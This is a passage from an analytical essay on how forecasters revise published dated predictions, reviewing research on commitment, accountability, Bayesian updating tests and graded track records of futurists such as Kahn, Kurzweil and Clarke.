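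Revised weather forecasts are closer to the case of a predicted date that keeps moving. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), Burgeno and Joslyn had people decide whether to close schools based on successive snow forecasts. Changes from one day to the next reduced people's trust in the forecasts, but inaccuracy reduced it more. A forecaster who hides a change of mind to protect their reputation therefore risks losing more trust later, if the audience learns the outcome. That takes a day or two for a snowstorm but years for a forecast about 2035, and until then the audience can see the revisions but not the errors.

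Readers may also expect one revision to be followed by another in the same direction. In *Forecasting Forecasts* (2015), Hohle and Teigen found that when experts had raised a probability, people expected them to raise it again. If a forecaster moves a date back by two years, readers may therefore expect an even later date.

These results probably conflict because the audiences wanted different things. People in an economic game are choosing a dependable partner, and sticking with a bad plan can signal loyalty. Investors and school officials need the right answer. A public forecaster may have both kinds of audience, with allies who see a revision as a retreat and users who want the latest number.

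### Is it the commitment or the belief?

All of this assumes that people resist changing a position because they have taken it, but they may resist because they still believe it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in the failing-product experiment mentioned earlier, which involved 142 MBA students and managers.

Participants read about a new engine valve and gave their opinion of its prospects. Those in the high-involvement group then decided whether to launch it. The researchers told them that success would put them on the fast track to senior management, and made anyone who launched it the brand manager. Those in the low-involvement group gave their opinions anonymously to a boss who made the decision, and in the scenario they then spent two years on another project.

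Everyone then learned that the valve had sold badly because of a production problem that nobody could fix. The figures showed that the company would do better to drop the product and sell the equipment. The researchers left out 12 people who had opposed the launch or whose own estimates did not justify it. Of the remaining 130, 52% chose to continue.

People in the high-involvement group were more likely to continue with the product. But once Biyalogorsky and colleagues controlled for participants' current ratings of its prospects, involvement no longer had a significant effect (p = .12). They also found no significant difference in how the two groups revised their beliefs. In both groups, people who had started out optimistic gave the bad news too little weight. They concluded that distorted beliefs, rather than involvement in the first decision, were the main cause of persistence.

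When news about a factor was bad, participants tended to decide that the factor mattered less than they had thought. Yet the valve's market share remained the most important influence on its profits despite the news. A forecaster who has published a dated scenario could do the same by deciding, after a milestone fails to arrive, that it was never very important, and this distortion would be easy to miss.

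The evidence that involvement doesn't matter is weaker. Taking beliefs into account mainly changed the uncertainty around involvement's estimated effect. The estimate itself barely moved, from 0.85 to 0.80 in log odds. An effect of 0.80 would more than double the odds of continuing, so with only 39 people left in the low-involvement group, the study may have been too small to detect a real effect. Even those 39 had stated their beliefs before the news arrived. The experiment shows that people can persist without a public decision to defend, but having one may still do harm.

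Evidence from real companies suggests that it also matters who makes the decision. Beshears and Milkman describe a study by Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) of 132 California banks over nine years, in which executive turnover predicted when banks wrote off bad loans. New executives had neither approved the loans nor spent years believing in them, so the study is no better at separating the effects of commitment from those of belief.

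If belief is the main problem, keeping a forecast private won't help much, and it would be better to get a new forecast from someone who never believed the story. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend something similar for companies, though they cite research on commercial lending that found changing the decision maker reduced persistence but didn't end it. They also recommend deciding in advance what evidence should end a project. This has helped in experiments too, but some managers ignored their own rules.

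## When accountability improves judgment

Publishing a forecast may make its author stubborn, but people who favour publishing expect accountability to outweigh that. Their argument has three premises:

- A date makes a claim checkable.
- Checking gives the forecaster feedback.
- Feedback improves the forecaster's later judgment.

To be checkable, a claim needs a clearly defined event as well as a date. *AI 2027* described the AI agents of mid-2025 as unreliable in practice, which could fit an agent that fails one task in ten or one that fails nine in ten. Vague words for probability also make claims hard to check. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context.

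Somebody also has to check the results, but according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the people who use forecasts rarely have the resources or the inclination to track them. Instead, they go by the forecaster's fame, institution or level of detail, which may even be signs of lower accuracy. A scenario also gives less feedback than its number of dates suggests. If a delay in the first event pushes back the next five, the six missed dates reflect one mistake.

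Feedback improves judgment when it is fast and frequent. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), 144 people estimated how poisonous invented bugs were from features such as leg length. They learned the right answer after each of 250 estimates, and their errors fell by almost half between the first 25 and the last 25. A forecaster who publishes a scenario about superhuman AI may wait years to learn whether a single prediction was right.

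Accountability could still help before any results come in, because people who expect to justify a judgment may think harder about it.

### Thinking before taking a position

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that for accountability to improve judgment, people need to expect questions from an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said that most other forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

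Each condition removes an easier alternative to thinking. People who know what the audience wants to hear can say that, and people who have already taken a position can defend it instead.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested this by asking 325 people for their opinions on four issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. The rest expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. The researchers told some of them that this person was liberal, told others that the person was conservative, and gave the rest no description. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the other half marked their position first.

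Coders then rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and someone who saw two sides without relating them scored 3.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

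Expecting an audience with unknown views made people's thinking more complex if they hadn't yet taken a position (p < .001) and less complex if they had (p < .01). Both groups knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves, so advance warning helped only if people did their thinking before committing themselves. When answers were confidential, taking a position first made no significant difference.

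People who thought first and knew their audience's views moved toward those views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, they averaged 5.5 when they expected a liberal audience, 4.4 when they expected a conservative one and 4.8 when they expected none. Professionals can do something similar. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting of advertising agency staff in which accountability sometimes led managers to stress the information their own colleagues would accept over the most accurate information. A forecaster whose readers all expect AI to arrive soon could move toward their dates in the same way.

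But complex thinking can still be inaccurate, and political opinions have no correct answer to check them against. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2 out of 7. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers also cite evidence that accountability can make people more easily distracted by information of little value.

If these results carry over to scenarios, publication should help an author's judgment beforehand and harm it afterwards. An author who expects critical strangers to read the story has a reason to look for its weak points while writing. After publication, the author has to justify to those readers a position already taken. Bolton's storytellers had also given their opinion of the product before they began, and they became more optimistic on one measure when they expected an interview.

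### Answering for reasoning or for results

Under process accountability, as in Bolton's experiment, people expect others to evaluate how they reached a judgment, while under outcome accountability they expect others to evaluate whether it proved accurate. Forecasters who publish a dated scenario can face both, since readers can question their reasoning right away and their accuracy later.

Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) in which people held accountable for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities than people held accountable for outcomes. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without any advice. However, process accountability also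 led people to use irrelevant information more often.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organisations, for two reasons. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability didn't know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, whereas employees usually do and can follow the approved procedure without thinking. The experiments also tended to offer the process group a respectful interview and the outcome group only a bonus for being right, so the process group may have done better because they felt valued.

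Accountability doesn't always improve judgment, even in the laboratory. Hoffmann and colleagues had participants make 250 estimates of how poisonous bugs were, and required some participants to explain 20 of their estimates well enough for someone else to reproduce them. This lowered people's confidence in those estimates but had no detectable effect on accuracy. A second experiment, with 110 people and a simpler rule for how poisonous the bugs were, gave the same result.

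The most relevant test is Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. It ran for ten months in the final year of the IARPA tournament, with 1,850 people and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June 2015. Everyone took the same training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

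- The outcome group answered only for accuracy.
- The process group received a monthly score for their reasoning. Half of it came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, and half from how useful other forecasters found their written explanations.
- The hybrid group received both scores, with equal weight.

A separate group answered for nothing. These are the Brier scores of each group's averaged forecasts, where lower is better:

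| What forecasters answered for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |
| Reasoning and accuracy | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.28 |

The outcome group beat the process group by a modest but statistically significant margin (p < .001). On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster scores 0.33 by giving the right answer a 59% chance and 0.28 by giving it 63%. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on questions asked early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones.

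The score of 0.41 isn't a fair baseline. Chang and colleagues did not assign that group randomly from the same pool, and its members received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably matters little, because an untrained group that was held accountable for accuracy scored 0.27.

The two groups in the random comparison also got feedback at different times. The outcome group saw their accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened but got a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only after the season. The outcome group may have improved because they saw their scores sooner, not because they had to answer for them. If so, forecasters could get much of the benefit by scoring themselves regularly in private.

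The process group did write more persuasive explanations. Other forecasters changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading one of its explanations, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's. Those changes improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. Answering for their reasoning made people better at convincing others but not better at forecasting, so how well someone defends a scenario may be a poor guide to its accuracy.

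### What a tournament adds to publicity

Forecasters in a tournament have to do much more than put their forecasts where others can see them:

| | Tournament | Published scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Organisers define each event and deadline | The author describes events in prose |
| Number | 137 in the ten-month experiment | A few major events, many of which depend on each other |
| Scoring | A rule that rewards honest probabilities | Usually none, because the story has no probabilities |
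| Results | Several a month | Some within months, the most important after years |
| Scorer | The organisers | Often nobody, or the authors themselves, as with *AI 2027* |

It matters who chooses the questions. US intelligence officials chose them for the IARPA tournament, whereas a scenario's author can fill the first year with events that almost everyone expects. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people held accountable for accuracy may add easy predictions or reclassify errors as "almost right". They compare this to managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year and so changed when they shipped goods.

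Tournament scoring also gives forecasters a reason to revise. In the ten-month experiment, the researchers scored each forecast for every day it stood. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, a forecaster gives the event an 80% chance, and it doesn't happen. Someone who never revises scores 1.28. Someone who drops to 20% halfway through scores 0.68, which is better, because the revised forecast counts for the remaining 50 days. A scenario writer has no such score to improve and may lose respect by revising.

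In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people become more self-critical and less inclined to justify themselves when they could soon be proved wrong. They cite their own team's forecasters, whose overconfidence was low, close to that of weather forecasters. This is plausible, but those forecasters had also received training, and many worked in teams. They were also still somewhat stubborn, losing more accuracy by reacting too little to news than by reacting too much.

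Before publishing a scenario, an author could add several of these features by listing the main events with definitions, deadlines and probabilities, and asking a critic to score them. The author can't make the results arrive sooner, so they would also need questions that resolve early, of the kind Scoblic and Tetlock proposed.

### How experts explain a failed forecast

Even clear feedback may not change a forecaster's mind. When events proved Tetlock's political experts wrong, many of them explained the failure away. LeCompte lists seven defences from *Expert Political Judgment*:

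- The test was unfair, for example because the conditions for the forecast were never met.
- An unlikely shock from outside upset events.
- The predicted event almost happened.
- The forecast was right but the timing was off.
- Nobody can predict such things.
- It was the right mistake to make, given what was at stake.
- It was bad luck.

Hedgehogs, the experts with one big theory, used these defences more than foxes did. They also learned less from being wrong. After a failed forecast, hedgehogs made 19% of the change in their views that Bayes' rule implied, and foxes made 59%. After a successful forecast, the figures were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes.

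Suppose a forecaster gives a theory a 50% chance of being right. One prediction then comes true, which is twice as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong, and another fails, which is half as likely. The two results cancel out, so the forecaster should end at 50%. At the rates above, a fox rises to 60% and returns to 50%, but a hedgehog rises to 63% and falls only to 60%.

Public embarrassment can't be the main cause, because Tetlock had promised these experts anonymity. They may still have wanted to look competent to the researchers, or to themselves.

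Having to explain a decision may even make people more tempted to use a near miss as an excuse. Markman and Tetlock's *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* found that whether people lost clearly or almost won affected them more when they were accountable for how they had made a decision than when they were accountable only for the result.

### A prediction that comes true two years late

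Suppose a scenario says that a leading AI lab will stop hiring programmers in spring 2028, and the lab actually stops in spring 2030. The author could use any of the seven defences:

| Defence | What the author might say | What the date changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair test | "I was assuming no new regulation." | Nothing, unless the story stated the assumption |
| Outside shock | "A war cut off the supply of chips." | Nothing |
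| Almost happened | "The lab froze hiring for two months in 2028." | Little, unless the story defined a hiring stop |
| Right but early | "It happened, just as I said." | Everyone can see that the error was two years |
| Unpredictable | "Nobody could have known the year." | The defence becomes awkward, because the author named one |
| Right mistake | "Better to warn people too early than too late." | Nothing, because this defends the warning and not its accuracy |
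| Bad luck | "2028 was the likeliest year, but never certain." | Nothing, unless the author gave probabilities |

Another complication, according to Tetlock and Mellers, is that a warning can prevent the event it predicts. If governments slowed AI development because they believed a scenario, the slowdown would be part of the reason its dates were wrong.

The date does rule out the reply that the event isn't due yet. Without it, the author could have said throughout 2028 and 2029 that the hiring stop was still coming, and then claimed a success in 2030. Because the scenario gave a date, the author has been wrong since the summer of 2028, and has nearly two years with a clear reason to revise and no late success to point to.

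Some of these defences can be true. Whether being two years early is a serious error depends on the alternatives, and a probabilistic forecast makes it possible to measure. Suppose two forecasters had given these chances that the lab would stop hiring by the end of each year:

| Deadline | Had it happened? | Fast forecaster | Brier score | Slow forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
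| 2028 | No | 70% | 0.98 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 2029 | No | 80% | 1.28 | 20% | 0.08 |
| 2030 | Yes | 90% | 0.02 | 30% | 0.98 |
| 2031 | Yes | 90% | 0.02 | 40% | 0.72 |
| 2032 | Yes | 90% | 0.02 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2033 | Yes | 90% | 0.02 | 60% | 0.32 |

Over the first three deadlines, the slow forecaster does much better, averaging 0.36 against the fast forecaster's 0.76. Over all six, the fast forecaster is slightly ahead, with 0.39 against 0.44. "Right but early" is therefore a fair defence only if all six deadlines count, so the forecasters need to agree on the deadlines before they know the outcome.

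Tetlock and Mellers give a real example of the same difficulty. An expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up in five to ten years was wrong about the timing, since it broke up in 1991, but was still much closer to the truth than most colleagues.

Forecasters also tend to apply these defences unequally. LeCompte reports that crediting experts for near misses narrowed the accuracy gap between hedgehogs and foxes, but that only implausibly generous credit closed it. The experts who claimed such credit for themselves were often unwilling to give it to their rivals. An author who thinks two years early is close enough should therefore say the same of a sceptic whose date was two years too late.

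## How to tell justified steadiness from failure to update

Forecasters who keep a forecast unchanged after a miss may be making excuses or using good judgment. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance in January and still gives it 40% in December. They may have ignored a year of news, or the news for and against the event may have cancelled out. If critics disagree about what the news meant, arguing won't settle which happened.

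Researchers can test forecasters without knowing the right forecast. The tests rely on the rule that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the forecaster at 40% is waiting for a new AI model, which is equally likely to move them to 55% or to 25%. The average is 40%, so they are consistent. If the possibilities were 65% and 35%, the average would be 50%, so they should already be at 50%. Mathematicians call a sequence that follows this rule a martingale.

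### Stating the odds beforehand

The most direct test starts by asking the forecaster, before an event, how confident they are in their theory, how likely the event is if the theory is right, and how likely it is if the theory is wrong. If the answers are 60%, 80% and 40%, and the event doesn't happen, then by Bayes' rule their confidence in the theory should fall from 60% to 33%.

Tetlock found that after failed forecasts, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs made 19%. At those rates, a fox would fall to 44% and a hedgehog only to 55%. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that hedgehogs sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Few experts of either kind spontaneously considered how likely an event would be if their own view were wrong, which they would need to estimate to work out how much a surprise should change that view.

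This test assumes the forecaster's own probabilities are sound. Someone who says in advance that a milestone is equally likely whether they are right or wrong can ignore a miss and still pass, but they then can't count a hit as support for their view.

### Revisions that predict the next revision

Most forecasters never state these odds, but many leave a series of forecasts. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test that requires only that series. If each forecast of an event already reflects all the news so far, earlier revisions shouldn't help predict the next one.

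Suppose bad news should cut a forecast of next year's economic growth from 3% to 1%. A prompt forecaster goes straight to 1%, while a sluggish one goes to 2%, then 1.5%, then 1.25%, and anyone who saw the first cut could have predicted the later ones. Across many forecasts, a positive correlation between successive revisions therefore suggests under-reaction. A negative correlation suggests that forecasters overreact and then correct themselves, or that their forecasts are noisy.

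Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, also found that forecasters took in shocks slowly, which fits a dislike of large, sudden changes. One would expect this pattern both from people who fear looking inconsistent in public and from people who privately stay too close to their last number, so it doesn't reveal the motive.

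Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, showed the opposite pattern. *Is Metaculus slow to update* looked at the median forecast on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that it tended to fall the day after it rose. The likely reason is noise, because the reversals seemed weaker on questions with more forecasters. But daily noise could hide a slow drift over months, so this doesn't show that the site's forecasts update fast enough.

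A stricter test is whether any information available at the time could have predicted the revision. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compared an official forecast with prices on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. When the two disagreed, the forecast moved toward the market about four times as far as the market moved toward the forecast. In Chicago, when the official forecast changed by 1°F, the market's estimate moved by less than 0.02°F around the time of publication, apparently because traders had already taken in the news. A critic could test a scenario author the same way, by checking whether the author's revisions keep moving toward estimates that other forecasters already held.

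Another variant tests whether the forecast itself, rather than the last revision, predicts the next change. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this test to look for entrenched beliefs in AI language models, partly on questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies it to AI agents. It counts a tendency for high probabilities to rise and low ones to fall as entrenchment, and the opposite pattern as over-reaction.

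That reading can mislead when the later changes come from real outcomes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, so events priced at 70% happen more than 70% of the time. Those prices will also tend to rise, but because they started too low, not because traders became more confident without new evidence.

### Movement and uncertainty

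Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proposed a test of whether someone changes their mind too much or too little overall. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule:

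expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

So people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting more certain. Here is a forecaster who goes from 30% to 50% to 60%, and then sees the event happen:

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 60% to 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The totals match here, but they needn't match on every path. Suppose a forecaster stays at 30% until the outcome is known. The movement is 0.49 if the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%, or 0.09 if it doesn't and the forecast drops to 0%. Neither equals 0.21, but the event should happen 30% of the time, so the average movement is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

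If a forecaster moves from p to a new probability q, and q equals p on average, then the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty both equal the average of q² minus p². This holds at every step, whatever pattern the forecaster's news arrives in, and a critic doesn't have to know what the news was.

A critic can use a single question to show that someone moves too much, but not that they move too little. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. But even a perfect forecaster can move very little. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe, and has a 50% chance of getting through a 100-day campaign without one. If they make none, a perfect forecaster goes from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, with a total movement below 0.003.

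We can therefore detect stubbornness only across many questions. For 200 independent questions that all start at 50%, the expected total movement is 50, and a total below 14.6 would be suspicious. For 20 questions, the same cautious method gives no lower limit. Augenblick and Rabin's main test needs less data, but a single scenario may still not provide enough independent questions.

The test can also miss errors in updates that start from 50%. Someone who always moved from 50% to 75%, whatever the news, would break the basic rule but still pass, because the movement in each step equals the uncertainty it removes.

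In these results from several groups, a value of 1 means the right amount of movement. The wage figures come from a US survey that Brown and Chan (2025) analysed with the same test in *How Much Can I Make*.

| Forecasts | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 3,408 tournament forecasters on 291 world events | 1.20 |
| A baseball website's win probabilities | 0.93 |
| Sports prices on the betting exchange Betfair | 1.05 |
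| Americans' expectations about their own wages | 5.18 |

The tournament forecasters revised their forecasts 20% too much, which is surprising given all the evidence that people revise too little. Those who revised a lot in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, so this seems to be partly a personal habit.

### Dates that slip without any error

A forecaster who keeps pushing a date back looks like someone who is slow to accept bad news. But suppose an event has a constant 13% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within five years is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%, so at the start of 2027 the median is the end of 2031. If the event doesn't happen, the correct forecasts are:

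| Start of | Chance by the end of 2031 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | End of 2031 |
| 2028 | 43% | End of 2032 |
| 2029 | 34% | End of 2033 |
| 2030 | 24% | End of 2034 |
| 2031 | 13% | End of 2035 |

The forecaster has made no mistake by always putting the event about five years away. The falling probabilities also follow the basic rule that a forecast should equal the average of its possible later values, weighted by their chances. At the start of 2027, the forecast is 50%. There is a 13% chance that the event will happen within the year, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and an 87% chance that it won't, which would lower the forecast to 43%. The weighted average is still 50%.

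Long runs of small cuts in probability are therefore normal for questions with deadlines, as long as an occasional large jump makes up for them. A critic who looks only at events that haven't happened yet misses the jumps. This is a problem for judging AI timelines, because forecasters don't think AGI has arrived yet.

Median dates are also difficult to judge, because next year's median will on average be a few months later than this year's, even when the 13% chance of an arrival in 2027 is included. Nordhaus's test works for average dates or the probability of arrival by a fixed deadline, but not for medians or most likely years. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends the idea to whole probability distributions, which would avoid the problem if forecasters published them. Augenblick and Rabin's test also requires knowing how wide a range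 of dates a forecaster thought possible. Without that, a critic can't say whether a three-year shift is large.

A critic who has the forecaster's old probabilities can work out how much drift to expect from the passage of time alone:

new chance by a date = (old chance by that date − old chance by now) ÷ (1 − old chance by now)

Only the difference between this number and the new forecast needs explaining. Suppose the forecaster in the table still gives a 50% chance by the end of 2031 when 2028 begins. Time alone should have lowered their forecast to 43%. They now think the event has about a 16% chance each year instead of 13%, so they have shifted toward faster progress even though their forecast is unchanged. The same correction applies to the revisions that Kokotajlo and colleagues made after *AI 2027*.

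The median date can also correctly slip by more than a year per year. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of the event is equally likely to be 25% or 5%. The median is about 5.1 years away. After a year without the event, the probability of the lower rate rises to 56%, and the median date moves about 20 months later. If the forecaster expects the yearly chance to rise, for example because AI companies are spending more each year, the median date should slip by less than a year.

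### Small steps from a good start

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 people in the IARPA tournament revised their forecasts on 481 questions. The average person made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at a time. The researchers divided people by how often and how far they moved on one set of questions, then scored them on another set. Lower Brier scores are better:

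| Usual pattern | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.29 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.37 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.39 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.43 |

Mellers and colleagues had also found that people who updated often were more accurate. But updating often and making small changes seem to help for different reasons. People who made small changes were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who updated often started out no better than others and improved as the question went on.

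Telling forecasters to make smaller changes would therefore probably not help. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change 30% smaller, the final Brier scores worsened by up to 4%. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones.

They also looked at people who returned to a question and entered the same number again, which is the closest thing in the data to deliberate steadiness. These repeated entries made up about 19% of forecasts. People who did this more often were slightly less accurate, once the researchers accounted for the size and frequency of their other changes. The predicted Brier score was 0.35 for someone who rarely repeated a forecast and 0.37 for someone who did so more than a third of the time. This small difference is very weak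 evidence about any one forecaster who stands firm.

These recalculations suggest that tournament forecasters moved slightly too little, while Augenblick and Rabin's test suggests they moved too much. Both can be true if people start out overconfident. Suppose someone starts at 90%, sees evidence that should take them to 20%, and moves only to 40%. The event then doesn't happen. Their total movement is 0.41 but their uncertainty falls by only 0.09, so they appear to have overreacted, even though they moved too little when the evidence came. An overconfident scenario author could therefore show a lot of movement and still be too slow to accept evidence.

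The tournament may also be a poor model for forecasts about AI, because most of its news came in small pieces. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where single events matter a lot, as in clinical drug trials. If an AI system suddenly did something a forecaster had thought was ten years away, a small change to the forecast would be the wrong response.

People may be especially bad at telling when to hold a forecast steady and when to change it. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial market data, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A scenario author could make both mistakes by shifting a forecast after every product launch and then barely changing it when a central prediction fails. The two errors could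 cancel out in a test of total movement, so a critic should check the responses to major and minor news separately.

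## The records of people who published dated futures

Most people who publish dated futures publish only one version, which isn't enough to test how they update their forecasts. Readers can still count how many of the dated claims came true, and almost everyone who has graded such records stopped there. Only a few cases also show what the authors did after seeing the results.

Most of these authors published lists of predictions, not stories. Their records therefore show how hard it is to predict when technology will change, but not whether narrative detail makes it harder.

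### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, the central figure in early scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel grade the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts independently rated each innovation from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the innovations had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

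The items the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business. It rated human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining lowest. The judges disagreed most about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, partly because they gave chances of up to about 83% to innovations on a separate "less likely" list. If they had put 90% on each of the hundred, their Brier score would have been about 0.90, far worse than the 0.50 they would have got by putting 50% on each. But they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so this reading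 may be too harsh.

A 45% hit rate could still reflect real knowledge, since many of the innovations were radical in 1967. Nobody asked other experts at the time to rate the same list, so there is no baseline. Kahn died in 1983 and never responded to the results.

### One forecaster, graded from 86% to 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He later graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. According to Hines, another futurist, Kurzweil rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that Kurzweil often cites.

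Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Other volunteers later graded his predictions for 2019. The programmer Dan Luu (2022) graded a different set, from a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner had cited as evidence of his accuracy.

| Grader | Predictions | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
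| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers, in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The volunteers' figures include predictions they rated "weakly true". The first three rows cover the same book and target year, so the drop from 86% to 30% comes almost entirely from differences in grading.

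Scores depend partly on how graders divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the intelligent roads false and the conventional local roads true. That is one hit out of two if the passage counts as two predictions, but a miss if it counts as one. When graders count the claims separately, an author can raise their score by adding an obvious claim to every bold one.

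The way ratings are combined also affects the results. Luu objects that the volunteers' percentages pool individual ratings, even though some volunteers skipped predictions. When Luu instead averages the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 round to "true". But only 32, or 30%, round to "false", while 52% of the individual ratings were "false". Averaging pulls scores toward the middle, so it hides clear misses as well as clear hits. The predictions for 2019 did badly by either method, since even among the individual ratings, "false" outnumbered "true" by almost three to one.

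### What counts as a hit

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes a larger study. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether anyone should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. In 2022 he had Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, collect predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of what the three had published outside fiction, and contractors scored what it found. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

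| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, without the ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the more generous percentages and called the overall record "fine". Luu thinks near misses should count as misses. Luu also argues that some of the hits weren't predictions at all, such as a passage saying that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", which no outcome could prove wrong.

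Most of these predictions had no date either, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 18 predictions with a clear result were dated, purely about technology and hard to make at the time. Asimov got 5 of 6 right, Clarke got 6 of 11, and Heinlein missed his only one. Asimov's hits include an impressive prediction from 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Still, 18 predictions by three people are little evidence about dated futures.

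Luu's own review is much harsher. Among the futurists on Wikipedia's list whose predictions were concrete enough to score, the best got 10% right. Luu graded alone and read every claim strictly, which can lower a score considerably. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004, and Luu gives them 4.5 out of 9 as written, but 7 or 8 if being roughly right is enough.

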